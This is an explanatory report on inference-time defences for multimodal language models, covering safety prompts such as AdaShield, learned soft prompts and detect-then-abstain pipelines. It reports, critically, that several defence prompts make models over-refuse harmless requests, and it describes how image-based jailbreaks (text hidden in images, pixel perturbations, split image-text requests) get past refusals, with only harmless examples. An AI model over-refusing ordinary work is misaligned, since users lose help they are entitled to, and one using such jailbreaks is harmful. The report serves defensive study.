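# Inference-Time Defences for Multimodal Models: Safety Prompts, Refined Defence Prompts and Detect-Then-Abstain Pipelines

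## What are inference-time defences, and which attacks do they address?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer anyway. Inference-time defences try to stop jailbreaks while the model is in use, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The simplest defence puts a paragraph of safety instructions before every request. Others inspect the request or the answer and can refuse on behalf of the model they protect, called the target model.

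### How an image reaches the language model

Most multimodal models consist of three parts in a row. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, describe them as a visual module, a connector and a textual module. The visual module is an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into a list of vectors recording what the picture shows. The connector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. It can be very small: in MiniGPT-4, an early open model, it is a single linear layer, in essence one matrix multiplication. The textual module, an ordinary language model, then receives everything as one sequence:

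input = [ C(E(image)), W(text) ]

E is the encoder, C is the connector, and W is the language model's table of word vectors. The model generates its answer from this sequence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The order in which developers build these parts causes the problem. The language model has usually finished its safety training, mostly on text, before developers attach the encoder and train the connector so that the model describes pictures correctly. Gong and colleagues conclude that the image vectors end up "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the text vectors. A picture of a word can therefore convey the word's meaning to the model without triggering the refusal that the typed word would. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) adds a second cause. Training a language model to handle images can weaken the refusals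 it had already learned, and the damage grows with the share of the weights that the training changes.

In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, and found an average attack success rate of 41% with text alone. The rate rose to 72% when they moved the key phrase of each question into an image that combined a generated picture with the written phrase. For questions about illegal activity, it rose from 5% to 77%. A generated picture without the writing brought the average to only 45%, so most of the increase came from the readable text. The researchers also had to reword each question once its key phrase had moved, so the image was not the only thing that changed.

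Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, held the harmful instruction constant and varied the image, using a harmless unrelated image as a control. On 313 harmful requests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 1.3% of the time with no image, 0.0% with the unrelated image and 28.4% with an attack image, so adding an image did not by itself make harmful answers more common. Four of the five models in their main panel showed this pattern.

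Models also differ greatly in which attacks they resist, so a low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a model will resist another. FigStep, an attack introduced by Gong and colleagues, succeeded 82.5% of the time on average against six open models in 2023. When Chen and colleagues repeated it, it succeeded at most 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 73% of the time on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. GPT-4o still failed more than 80% of the time against a different attack, which disguises the writing in the image.

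### The classes of attack

A structure-based attack puts the harmful content into the image, as readable text or a recognisable object, and keeps the typed request innocuous. A harmless example is a photograph of a card that reads "sourdough bread", with a typed request for the steps to make whatever the card names. The typed request doesn't name the topic, so a filter that reads only typed text cannot detect the harmful content. The attacker needs no special access and very little computing power.

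In a perturbation-based attack, the attacker uses optimisation to find small pixel changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that push the model towards a chosen output. A beach photograph might look the same as before while the model describes a library. Ye and colleagues explain that images suit this method because pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can adjust them in tiny steps, whereas text changes only by whole tokens. The attacker normally needs the weights of the target model, or of a model similar enough that an image altered using it also works on the target.

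The distinction between these two classes comes from *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and it matters for the choice of defence. Purifiers, which remove adversarial noise from an image, and adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images, have had some success against perturbations. Wang and colleagues argue that such methods do little against a structure-based attack. A legible word is part of the image's content, so a purifier that preserves the content will preserve the word too.

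In the remaining class, the attacker splits the harm between a harmless-looking text and a harmless-looking image. For example, a photograph shows guests crouching behind a sofa under a "Happy birthday Anna" banner, and the text asks the model to describe the scene in a message to Anna before she arrives. Each is harmless alone, but together they spoil the surprise. A defence that checks the image and the text separately will pass both. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places such attacks at the point where the model fuses its inputs.

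*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) graded 3,801 image-text pairs by how well the image and the text each hide the harmful intent, from openly harmful to innocent on its own. Across all the pairs, 17 models gave harmful answers at rates from 11% to 56%. Split attacks, in which both halves look innocent, did not clearly draw the most harmful answers, and models often missed the point of them. With the most innocent texts, the share of relevant answers fell from 93% to 51% as the images became more innocent too. Shi and colleagues suggest that an attacker may do better with an image that hints at the harm and a text that does not. Better models may lose this protection, since it depends on failing to understand the request.

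The classes overlap. Li and colleagues list FigStep both as an attack through a single input and as an attack on the fusion of inputs, because its typed text looks harmless but its image does not.

### Where a defence can act

Suppose a hardware shop runs a chat assistant on a multimodal model, and a customer uploads a photograph of a product label and asks how to use the product. The shop's software combines the photograph and the question with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. A defence prompt is a set of safety instructions that the operator adds to the system prompt or to the customer's request. AdaShield is a defence of this kind.

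The software can also check the input before the target model runs. A common tool for this is a guard model, a separate model that classifies a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. If the guard model flags the request, the system abstains, usually by sending a fixed refusal without passing the request to the target model.

Otherwise the request enters the target model, whose layers compute intermediate values called internal states. A defence can read these states for signs of an attack, or steer them by adding a vector that moves them away from patterns typical of jailbreaks. The model then scores every candidate for the next token, picks one and repeats. Defences that change decoding act at this stage. One method that Li and colleagues describe uses a learned safety score to favour safer continuations at each step.

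The system can also check the model's draft answer, then block it, rewrite it or have the model generate a new one.

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) divides this path into four levels: input, encoder, generator and output. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) separates defences outside the model from defences inside it, which is more practical for an operator. Prompts, input checks and answer checks can work with access only to the target model's inputs and outputs. Steering needs access to the internal states, and changes to decoding generally need the token scores. This report focuses on defence prompts and detect-then-abstain pipelines, which pair a check with a refusal, and covers steering and decoding only for comparison.

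### What operators gain and what they give up

Wang and colleagues give two reasons to avoid retraining. Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computing and many labelled examples, and many operators cannot do it at all because they reach the model only through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. These operators can still write a defence prompt or put a guard model in front of the model.

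Inference-time defences leave the model's underlying weakness in place. The target model can still produce the harmful answer, and if an input gets past the defence, only the model's original safety training can prevent that answer. Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can leave the defence out. The defence also adds overhead each time it runs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of defences for text-only models, notes that fine-tuning adds minimal overhead at inference, while many defences add substantial overhead in training or in use. An adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence, can also change the attack to get around it.

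### The three quantities in the trade-off

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack inputs that get a harmful answer. Each study applies its own scoring rule, so ASRs from different papers are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that their results differed by up to 18 percentage points from those of a second automated judge.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers who test a detector by itself usually report its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags as unsafe. A low rate can still mean many wrong refusals, because most users are not attackers. For example, if 10 of 10,000 requests are attacks, a detector that catches 9 of them and has a false positive rate of 2% will also flag about 200 harmless requests, so more than 95% of the refusals will be wrong.

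Overhead is the extra time or computation a defence adds, relative to the undefended model. If an answer takes 2 seconds without the defence and 3 seconds with it, the overhead is 50%.

No single one of these figures is enough to judge a defence. A system that refuses every request has an ASR of zero and almost no overhead, but it is useless. Improving one figure often worsens another. A stricter threshold lowers ASR but raises over-refusal, and a second guard model may reduce both but adds overhead.

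### The test sets that recur

Papers on these defences repeatedly use four test sets. One is SafeBench, which later papers often call FigStep, after the attack. It contains 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of ten topics. Gong and colleagues generated the questions with GPT-4, reviewed them by hand and turned them into images of text.

MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question comes with three images (a generated picture, the key phrase in writing, and the two combined), which makes 5,040 question-image pairs. Some papers, including AdaShield, call its attack QR, for "query-relevant". Averages on this set can be misleading because three of the scenarios cover legal, financial and health advice, where LLaVA-1.5-7B was already counted as failing between 79% and 92% of the time on text alone. A defence can therefore lower the average considerably by refusing to give such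 advice.

*JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces JailBreakV-28K, the largest of the four. Of its 28,000 cases, 20,000 pair 5,000 text jailbreaks with four kinds of image: blank, random noise, natural photograph and generated picture. Luo and colleagues found that these text jailbreaks worked whatever the image showed, so most of the set tests the model's language side. They built the other 8,000 cases with FigStep and the query-relevant attack. A defence that does well on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and these 8,000 cases has therefore been tested against only two attack methods.

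Researchers mostly measure ordinary ability with *MM-Vet* (2023), which uses a language model to grade free-form answers. Its 218 questions cover six abilities, which *MM-Vet v2* (2024) lists as recognition, knowledge, spatial awareness, language generation, reading text in images, and mathematics. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, reports MM-Vet scores before and after each defence, so a drop indicates lost ability. A one-point drop amounts to only about two questions. Because MM-Vet's questions concern everyday matters, its scores reveal little about how a defence treats a harmless question that looks dangerous, such as a parent's question about what to do after a spill, sent with a photograph of a bleach bottle.

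## What does a fixed safety prompt do, and which parts of it matter?

A fixed safety prompt is the same for every request. AdaShield-S, the static version of AdaShield, is a useful case because Wang and colleagues tested it with parts removed, and other researchers have since tried it on other models.

### The four parts of AdaShield-S

The prompt has fewer than 70 words. It tells the model to first check the image for text or objects that suggest harmful activity, and not to act on any it finds. The model must then consider the image and the typed request together. If the content is harmful, the model must answer "I am sorry". Otherwise it must carry out the request safely and correctly.

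The image check targets structure-based attacks. Doing the two checks in order imitates chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in steps, although AdaShield-S does not require the model to write the steps down. Wang and colleagues included the set refusal phrase because they found that models kept complying unless the prompt specified a response. The last clause is meant to limit over-refusal. Without it, a hardware shop's assistant that sees hazard symbols on a bottle of drain cleaner has instructions for refusing the customer but none for helping.

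On LLaVA-1.5-13B, AdaShield-S cut ASR from 76% to 24% on QR (the MM-SafetyBench attack) and from 70% to 26% on FigStep. The defence prompt that Gong and colleagues had published with FigStep lowered ASR only to 70% and 65%. That older prompt worked better on CogVLM, another open model, than on LLaVA, but ASR was still 38% on QR and 20% on FigStep, compared with 16% and 0% for AdaShield-S. It also cut CogVLM's MM-Vet score from 50.0 to 27.4, while AdaShield-S cut it to 45.9. AdaShield-S still did poorly on legal, financial and health questions, so Wang and colleagues developed AdaShield-A, which chooses a prompt to suit the input.

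### Removing the parts one at a time

The table gives the ASRs, in per cent, that Wang and colleagues measured for the full prompt and three cut-down versions.

| Prompt | LLaVA, QR | LLaVA, FigStep | CogVLM, QR | CogVLM, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.8 | 70.5 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| Full AdaShield-S | 24.4 | 26.1 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| No set refusal phrase | 64.6 | 62.1 | 74.7 | 80.8 |
| Image check without joint check | 23.6 | 0.2 | 41.6 | 24.4 |
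| Joint check without image check | 24.6 | 11.6 | 39.4 | 0.2 |

The set refusal phrase makes by far the largest difference. Without it, the prompt still tells the model to refrain from engaging with harmful content, but it lowers LLaVA's ASR on QR by only about 11 points, compared with 51 for the full prompt. An instruction to output three particular words may be easier to follow than an instruction to hold back. Wang and colleagues' keyword scoring probably exaggerates the difference, though, because a model that declined in its own words could count as jailbroken, while the full prompt supplies one of the phrases that the scoring counts as a refusal.

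The case for having both checks is weaker. On LLaVA, the image check without the joint check did as well as the full prompt on QR and far better on FigStep. The averages over the four columns are about 17% for the full prompt, 19% for the joint check and 22% for the image check. The full prompt's lead over the joint check comes entirely from CogVLM on QR. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two checks complement each other. Their figures support this for CogVLM but not for LLaVA, where a shorter prompt worked better.

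The clearest evidence that inspecting the image helps comes from two simpler prompts that differ in one word. One tells the model to check whether the "instruction" is harmful, and the other tells it to check whether the "image" is. Changing "instruction" to "image" lowered LLaVA's ASR on FigStep from 54% to 42%. On QR, the change made almost no difference to LLaVA's ASR and lowered CogVLM's by five points.

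When Wang and colleagues removed the clause about harmless requests, CogVLM's score on MM-Vet fell from 45.9 to 14.3 and LLaVA's fell from 35.2 to 29.8. Without that clause, the prompt is full of warnings and describes no response except a ready-made refusal, which may explain the drops.

### A perfect safety score from a useless model

Even with that clause in place, a safety prompt can make a model almost useless. On MiniGPT-v2-13B, AdaShield-S reduced ASR to 0% on both attacks, but the model's MM-Vet score fell from 14.8 to 1.4, equivalent to answering about three of the 218 questions correctly.

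The undefended model had also given few harmful answers on FigStep. Its attack success rate was 96% by keyword scoring, but when Wang and colleagues had a GPT model recheck the answers, only 3% addressed the harmful request. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from replacing useless answers with "I am sorry".

*The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for AdaShield's adaptive version. On MiniGPT-v2 7B, it kept ASR at 0% on three sets of harmful requests but raised refusals of ordinary MM-Vet questions from 12% to 76%.

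### General caution or better discrimination

A prompt can lower ASR by making the model more cautious about everything, or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for each effect in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-13B harmful and harmless requests with images and had it output 0 or 1, with one digit meaning "comply" and the other "refuse". They used the probability of the "refuse" digit as the refusal probability. They ran each request twice, swapping the digits' meanings, and averaged the two probabilities because a model may favour one digit whatever it stands for.

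They then compared the model with and without each defence:

mean shift = average refusal probability with the defence − average without it

distance change = gap between harmful and harmless requests with the defence − gap without it

The mean shift was calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests. The gap between the two groups is a statistical distance that grows as their refusal probabilities overlap less. A prompt that makes the model more cautious in general raises both averages without reliably changing the gap, while one that helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones widens it.

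A prompt that only makes a model more cautious can seem to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones if the test is easy. Suppose harmful requests start with a refusal probability of 0.4 and harmless ones with 0.1, and the model refuses at 0.5 or above. A prompt that adds 0.2 to every probability makes the model refuse all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, although it is no better at telling them apart. The model would also refuse a harmless request that looks dangerous and starts at 0.35.

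Long and colleagues tested AdaShield-S with an added opening line about being helpful, harmless and honest. Like the other safety prompts they tried, it mainly made the model more cautious in general. The model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when it first described the image, or stated what the user wanted, and then answered with that text as a hint. They found the same two patterns on three newer models, including Qwen2-VL and Pixtral. However, the test is limited because the way a model classifies a request does not always match what it does when asked to answer it. Across defences, the rank correlation between the two was a moderate 0.59.

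The prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's refusal rate for harmful MM-SafetyBench requests from 10% to 18%, and the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97% to 96%. Long and colleagues also used MOSSBench, whose harmless requests look dangerous. The refusal rate for harmful requests on that benchmark rose from 30% to 47%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 96% to 92%.

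The wording of the prompt also mattered, at least for this model. A long written policy listing what the model should and should not do in nine areas raised refusals on MM-SafetyBench from 10% to only 12%. Six worked examples, half of them refusals, raised them to 25%.

These gains are much smaller than those Wang and colleagues reported for nearly the same prompt on the same model and benchmark. With the prompt, LLaVA failed 24% of the time in their study but still answered 82% of the harmful requests in the later one by Long and colleagues. Both teams used keyword scoring, but they drew different samples, and Long and colleagues put the text in the system prompt. Neither team tested what caused the difference. An operator can't assume that a published reduction will carry over to a slightly different set-up.

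### Combining defences

Long and colleagues also paired defences and found that two that both increase caution reinforced each other strongly. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 12% of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests with the AdaShield-style prompt alone, 20% with safety fine-tuning alone and 56% with both. With both, it still answered 93% of harmless requests. Over-refusal was clearer on MOSSBench, where the 13B model with the same pair answered only 62% of harmless requests.

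Pairing a cautious prompt with a step that helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones should cause fewer needless refusals than the prompt alone, and Long and colleagues recommend the pair for general use. On MM-SafetyBench, adding a statement of the user's intention to the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests from 12% to 36% without increasing its refusals of harmless ones. But on MOSSBench the same model answered 86% of harmless requests with the pair and 96% with the prompt alone. On a larger model, the pair raised refusals of harmful requests by two points and lowered answers to harmless ones by two. The pair therefore improves the balance between safety and helpfulness mainly when the harmless requests look harmless.

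The safety prompt worked badly in one combination. When a caption replaced the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B with the prompt refused 96% of harmful requests but answered only 25% of harmless ones.

### The same instruction on different models

If adding an image gets a harmful request past a model's refusals, an obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore the image. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, using harmful requests that each model had refused when sent without an image. They tried a plain instruction and an emphatic one written to look like a critical system message.

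With an attack image, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 16% of the requests. It refused 14% when the plain instruction was added and 22% with the emphatic one. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the plain instruction raised refusals from 32% to 71%, and the emphatic one raised them no further. On Pixtral-12B, only the emphatic instruction had much effect. In one set of runs, it raised refusals from 19% to 81%, while the plain one raised them to 21%. Each figure is based on only 47 to 65 requests, but the differences on Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral are too large to be due to chance.

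Yin and colleagues compared the instruction with three ways of steering the model's internal states. On Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction did better than the best steering method, which reached a 65% refusal rate, and it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images by at most about one point. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, one steering method reached 71%, compared with 28% for the emphatic instruction. All these results come from a fixed set of attacks, with refusals counted by matching phrases at the very start of the answer.

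The instruction does not seem to work by making the model ignore images. Qwen2.5-VL evidently still used the pictures, since it scored 73.5% on one set of harmless picture questions both with and without the instruction, but only 26.5% when the researchers removed the pictures. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the instruction moved the internal states further from those of the text-only request rather than undoing the image's effect. The instruction may act as a warning that makes some models more likely to treat a request as harmful, though Yin and colleagues did not test this.

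LLaVA also responds weakly to other prompts. *SafetyReminder*, the conference version of a paper by Tang, Xin and colleagues, tested a short fixed reminder to be responsible. On FigStep, the reminder lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR only from 75% to 72%, but it lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's from 27% to 5%. After similar results with AdaShield, the earlier version had suggested that such prompts work well on models with strong safety training but poorly on models with little. If so, a prompt relies on refusals the model has already learned, and LLaVA has learned few.

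The reminder gave neither model much protection against perturbation-based attacks. Under one such attack, ASR with the reminder was 85% on LLaVA and 95% on Qwen2-VL, about two points below the undefended rates.

### Prompts that a computer learns

A safety prompt can also be a soft prompt, which is a short series of vectors instead of words. The vectors are in the format the model uses for tokens, and training sets their values while the model's weights stay frozen. An operator must be able to feed vectors directly into the model to use a soft prompt, which isn't possible with most models behind an API.

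The Safety Reminder is a four-token soft prompt that the system inserts into the answer instead of the request. Tang and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models often give harmful content and then end with a warning that it is dangerous or illegal. They call this delayed safety awareness and designed the soft prompt to make the warning come earlier.

They trained it on 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples. For a harmful request they took a harmful answer, cut it off partway, added the soft prompt and adjusted the vectors to make a refusal the likely continuation. For a harmless request they cut off a good answer in the same way and adjusted the vectors so that the model would carry on undisturbed. In outline, training minimises

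loss = − log p(refusal | harmful request, partial answer, soft prompt) − log p(rest of answer | harmless request, partial answer, soft prompt) + 0.05 × classification loss

The classification loss favours internal states that let a simple classifier tell harmful cases from harmless ones. In use, the Safety Reminder pauses generation every 16 tokens, provisionally appends the soft prompt and runs the classifier. If the score passes a threshold, the soft prompt stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes it and the answer continues.

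In the conference version, average ASR over three sets of harmful requests and three optimised attacks fell from 76% to 5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 50% to 5% on Qwen2-VL-7B. MM-Vet scores hardly changed, and refusals of its questions rose by at most 1.4 points, although MM-Vet contains few harmless questions that look dangerous. These results are far better than any fixed prompt achieved on LLaVA in the same tests.

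The ablations gave similar results to those of AdaShield-S. When Tang and colleagues trained the soft prompt for classification only, average ASR on four of the tests stayed at 75%, against 6% with the full loss. Recognising harm was of little use until the model had also learned what to output, which a written prompt specifies with a set refusal phrase. In the earlier version, leaving the harmless examples out of training brought ASR to 1% or less but lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score from 31.0 to 28.7, a milder form of what happened when AdaShield-S's clause about harmless requests was removed.

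### Where the prompt goes

Wang and colleagues print AdaShield-S with the user's request at the end, but their ablation variants refer to the instruction "above", as if the request came first. In *Enhanced MLLM Black-Box Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Zhong, Fok and Thing (2025) took the original defence prompt to come after the request, and tried putting it first because they reasoned that models tend to give more weight to earlier text.

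Zhong and colleagues found that placing the safety prompt before the request instead of after it lowered ASR against HADES, a structure-based attack, on all three models they tested. ASR fell from 8% to 6% on LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 37% to 34% on MiniGPT-4 and from 23% to 14% on DeepSeek-VL2-small. DeepSeek's undefended ASR was 28%, so the move nearly tripled the prompt's effect, from a 5-point reduction to a 14-point one. Against the researchers' own stronger attack, the move lowered ASR by 7 points on LLaVA and by less than 1 on MiniGPT-4. They reported only ASR for this comparison, so the new order may also have increased over-refusal.

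For learned prompts, Tang and colleagues compared the Safety Reminder with a soft prompt trained on the same data but placed before the request. The two did about equally well against ordinary harmful requests. Against perturbed images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average ASR was 62% with the prompt in front and 4% with the Safety Reminder. The prompt in front also cut Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score from 59.0 to 31.3, while the Safety Reminder left it at 55.8. The two differ in when they apply as well as where, since the prompt in front is present for every request and the Safety Reminder stays in the answer only when the classifier detects a risk.

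## How is a defence prompt refined automatically and matched to each input?

AdaShield-A picks a prompt for each request from a pool prepared in advance. These prompts are more specific than a single warning used for every request. Other methods write new safety text for each input or add sample exchanges instead of instructions.

### How AdaShield-A builds its pool

AdaShield-A learns from a small set of known attacks, each consisting of an image and its typed text. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Appendix For AdaShield*, give the sizes. They used 50 FigStep queries for training, 20 for validation and 430 for testing. For QR, the numbers were 156, 76 and 1,448. Each training query goes through five steps:

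1. The target model receives the attack together with the current defence prompt, which at first is AdaShield-S. If the model refuses, the procedure skips to step 4.
2. If the model complies, a second language model, called the defender, receives the failed prompt and the harmful answer. It writes a new prompt and a short reason for the change. The defender is Vicuna-13B, an open text-only model.
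3. The target model faces the attack again with the new prompt, and a keyword check looks for phrases such as "I am sorry". If there are none, the new failure goes back to the defender, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
4. The system tries each successful prompt on the validation queries and discards those that do not generalise.
5. GPT-4 rephrases the remaining prompts for variety. The system keeps the rephrased versions that still work and stores each with the query that produced it.

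The defender needs only the target model's written answers, so an operator can build a pool for a model behind an API.

The defender's instructions name the forbidden topic, state the safety rule for that topic and set out the same plan as AdaShield-S, including the reply "I am sorry". This guidance may explain why the starting prompt matters so little. Wang and colleagues also started the refinement from AdaShield-S without its set refusal phrase, a version that barely works by itself. The finished pool still lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's ASR on QR to 18%, compared with 15% when they started from the full prompt.

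The refined prompts are more specific, but some would be unusable outside a benchmark. One instructs the model to begin every reply to a financial question with "I am sorry" and to offer no suggestions. This works well on QR, where all the financial questions count as harmful, but a bank could not use it in its assistant. Another instructs the model to follow the guidelines of "scenario 13-Gov_Decision", which is a label from the benchmark.

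The appendix is unclear about the validation test in step 4. It states that a prompt enters the pool if its ASR on the validation queries is below a threshold α, set to 0.8. Under that rule, a higher α admits weaker prompts, which should make the defence worse. But the appendix's curve shows ASR falling as α rises, and the text says higher values produce a pool that generalises better. A limit of 0.8 would also exclude very few prompts, since LLaVA's undefended ASR on QR is only 76%. The curve would make sense if α were the minimum share of validation attacks that a prompt must block, or if a looser filter helped by leaving more prompts to choose from. Anyone rebuilding the defence should check which rule the code applies.

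### How AdaShield-A picks a prompt

In use, AdaShield-A compares each request with the stored queries. It relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn images and texts into vectors, with similar content producing similar vectors. AdaShield-A computes one vector for the typed text and one for the image, scales each to length 1 and joins them:

z = [ text vector, image vector ]

AdaShield-A then finds the stored query whose z has the highest cosine similarity to the request's z. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when their directions are identical. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold β, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.7, AdaShield-A adds the prompt stored with that query. Otherwise it adds no prompt.

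Because the two halves have equal length, the result is the average of two separate similarities:

similarity = (text similarity + image similarity) / 2

Suppose a request pairs an image of black writing on a white background with a typed sentence much like one in the pool. Its text similarity to the nearest stored query is 0.96 and its image similarity is 0.74. The average is 0.85, so AdaShield-A adds the defence prompt stored with that query. Now suppose a hardware shop's customer sends a photograph of a drain cleaner label and asks how long to leave the product in the pipe. The text similarity is 0.56 and the image similarity is 0.48, which average 0.52, so AdaShield-A adds no defence prompt.

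That is the right outcome for the customer, but the same rule applies to an attack in a new format. If a harmful request scores 0.62 and 0.54, the average is 0.58 and the model again receives no defence prompt, not even AdaShield-S. The pool contains only attacks, so AdaShield-A treats any request that doesn't resemble them as harmless. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares AdaShield-A with other defences, describes this skipping as a way to avoid unnecessary caution. An operator could use AdaShield-S for unfamiliar requests instead, but that would bring back its over-refusal.

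Averaging also lets a close match in text or image make up for a poor match in the other. If the typed text matches exactly, the image similarity only needs to exceed 0.4. Structure-based attacks often reuse their typed text, and the two QR examples that Wang and colleagues print in full have identical typed sentences. AdaShield-A may therefore recognise many test attacks partly by a stock sentence, which an attacker could reword.

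With a higher β, AdaShield-A adds defence prompts to fewer requests. On LLaVA, the MM-Vet score rose as β increased, but so did the attack success rate on QR.

An operator can respond to a new attack by adding it to the pool, but only after someone has noticed it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Defense*, Yang, Chen and colleagues similarly use a database of known attacks to protect text-only models, aiming to adapt to new attack strategies without costly retraining.

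### Where the improvement comes from

AdaShield-A refines a pool of defence prompts and retrieves the best match for each input. Wang and colleagues ran two tests that help separate the effects of refinement and retrieval. In one, they picked a prompt from the pool at random. In the other, they swapped the pools of LLaVA-1.5-13B and CogVLM, so that each model used prompts refined on the other. The table gives the ASRs in per cent.

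| Prompt | LLaVA, QR | LLaVA, FigStep | CogVLM, QR | CogVLM, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaShield-S | 24.43 | 26.05 | 16.07 | 0.00 |
| Retrieved from the other model's pool | 22.26 | 25.43 | 7.33 | 0.47 |
| Random from the model's own pool | 18.20 | 11.67 | 4.56 | 0.00 |
| Retrieved from the model's own pool | 15.22 | 10.47 | 1.37 | 0.00 |

With LLaVA on QR, AdaShield-A improves on the static prompt by 9.2 points. Choosing a refined prompt at random gives 6.2 of those points, so matching the prompt to the input adds 3.0. On FigStep, matching adds 1.2 of the 15.6 points. The test may understate the value of matching a little, because the random version apparently adds a prompt to every query, while AdaShield-A adds none to queries below the threshold.

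When Wang and colleagues swapped the pools, the prompts transferred well in only one direction, although the paper concludes that they transfer between models. LLaVA's prompts cut CogVLM's ASR on QR by more than half. On LLaVA, CogVLM's prompts were only 2.2 points better than the static prompt on QR and 0.6 points better on FigStep, and even a random prompt from LLaVA's own pool did better than a matched one from CogVLM's. Refinement seems to correct the failures of one model, so an operator who switches to a new model should probably rebuild the pool.

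The scores in the table also favour refined prompts, because the keyword check that guided the refinement resembles the one that produced the scores. When a GPT model rechecked LLaVA's answers on FigStep, ASR was 22% with AdaShield-A, about twice the keyword figure, and 36% with AdaShield-S. AdaShield-A still did better, but both rates were higher than under the keyword check.

The retrieval step may matter more for harmless requests. On MM-Vet, CogVLM scored 51.0 with AdaShield-A, five points more than with AdaShield-S and slightly above its undefended score. MiniGPT-v2-13B, which AdaShield-S had made almost useless, scored 13.9, about one point below its undefended score. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to the threshold, which lets harmless questions through without a defence prompt. If so, the scores are little guide to how the models respond when a harmless question does receive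 a refined prompt. They are also hard to reconcile with the frequent refusals that Tang and colleagues found when they tried the adaptive version on the 7B model.

### New topics and alarming-looking requests

To test AdaShield-A on unseen topics, Wang and colleagues divided QR's 13 topics into seven "easy" ones, including fraud and hate speech, and six "hard" ones, including legal opinion and health consultation. They built a pool from each group and a third from all the topics.

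LLaVA's ASR on the hard topics was 27% with the pool from the easy topics, compared with 17% for the pool from all topics. The defence generalised very well from hard topics to easy ones. The pool from the hard topics gave an ASR of 11% on the easy topics, slightly lower than the 13% from the pool built on the easy topics.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the training examples matters. Another possible reason is that prompts for the hard topics often instruct the model to refuse a whole subject, which could lower ASR on any topic. MM-Vet scores for the three pools would help distinguish these explanations, but the appendix doesn't include them. The unseen topics also came from the same attack method, so the experiment tests AdaShield-A on new subjects but not on new kinds of attack.

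*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested AdaShield-A on requests that differ much more from FigStep and QR. On the harmless requests in MOSSBench, AdaShield-A raised the refusal rate from 7% to 27% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 24% to 37% for Qwen3-VL-32B, and from 18% to 58% for Idefics-9B, an older open model.

They also used MSSBench, which pairs the same innocent question with a safe image and an unsafe one. For example, a user might ask how to run faster and attach a picture of a park or of a cliff edge. In the chat part of the test, AdaShield-A raised LLaVA's accuracy on unsafe cases from 2.5% to 16%, but its accuracy on safe cases fell from 99.5% to 86%. The average stayed at 51%, about what a model would score by answering everything. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the average rose from 54% to 57%.

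The adaptive prompts therefore made LLaVA more cautious without making it better at telling the two kinds of case apart, much as Long and colleagues found for the static prompt. However, Liu and colleagues describe their version as choosing between strict and relaxed prompts, so it may have added a prompt even to unfamiliar requests, which the original would have left unchanged.

### RapGuard: a prompt based on the model's own analysis

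A stored prompt can be specific to a topic but not to the details of a request. *SHIELD*, by Ren, Dras and Naseem, partly tailors the prompt to each request. It classifies the type of harm, composes a safety prompt from guidance for that category, and specifies whether to block, reframe or forward the request. It lowered jailbreak rates in tests on five models and five benchmarks.

*RapGuard* (Jiang, Tan and Yue, 2024) has the target model itself analyse each risky request. In the paper's example, a user asks how to teach a child to buy "this drink" and attaches a photograph of alcohol. A general safety prompt may miss the problem because neither the text nor the picture is alarming alone.

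RapGuard first has the model draft an answer without any defence prompt. The same model then reads the request and the draft and judges whether the draft is safe. If it is, the user receives the draft. If not, the model writes a rationale, which is a short analysis of the risks in the image and text together. The system turns this rationale into a defence prompt, puts it before the original request and has the model answer again. A request takes two model calls if the draft passes and four if it fails, compared with one call without the defence.

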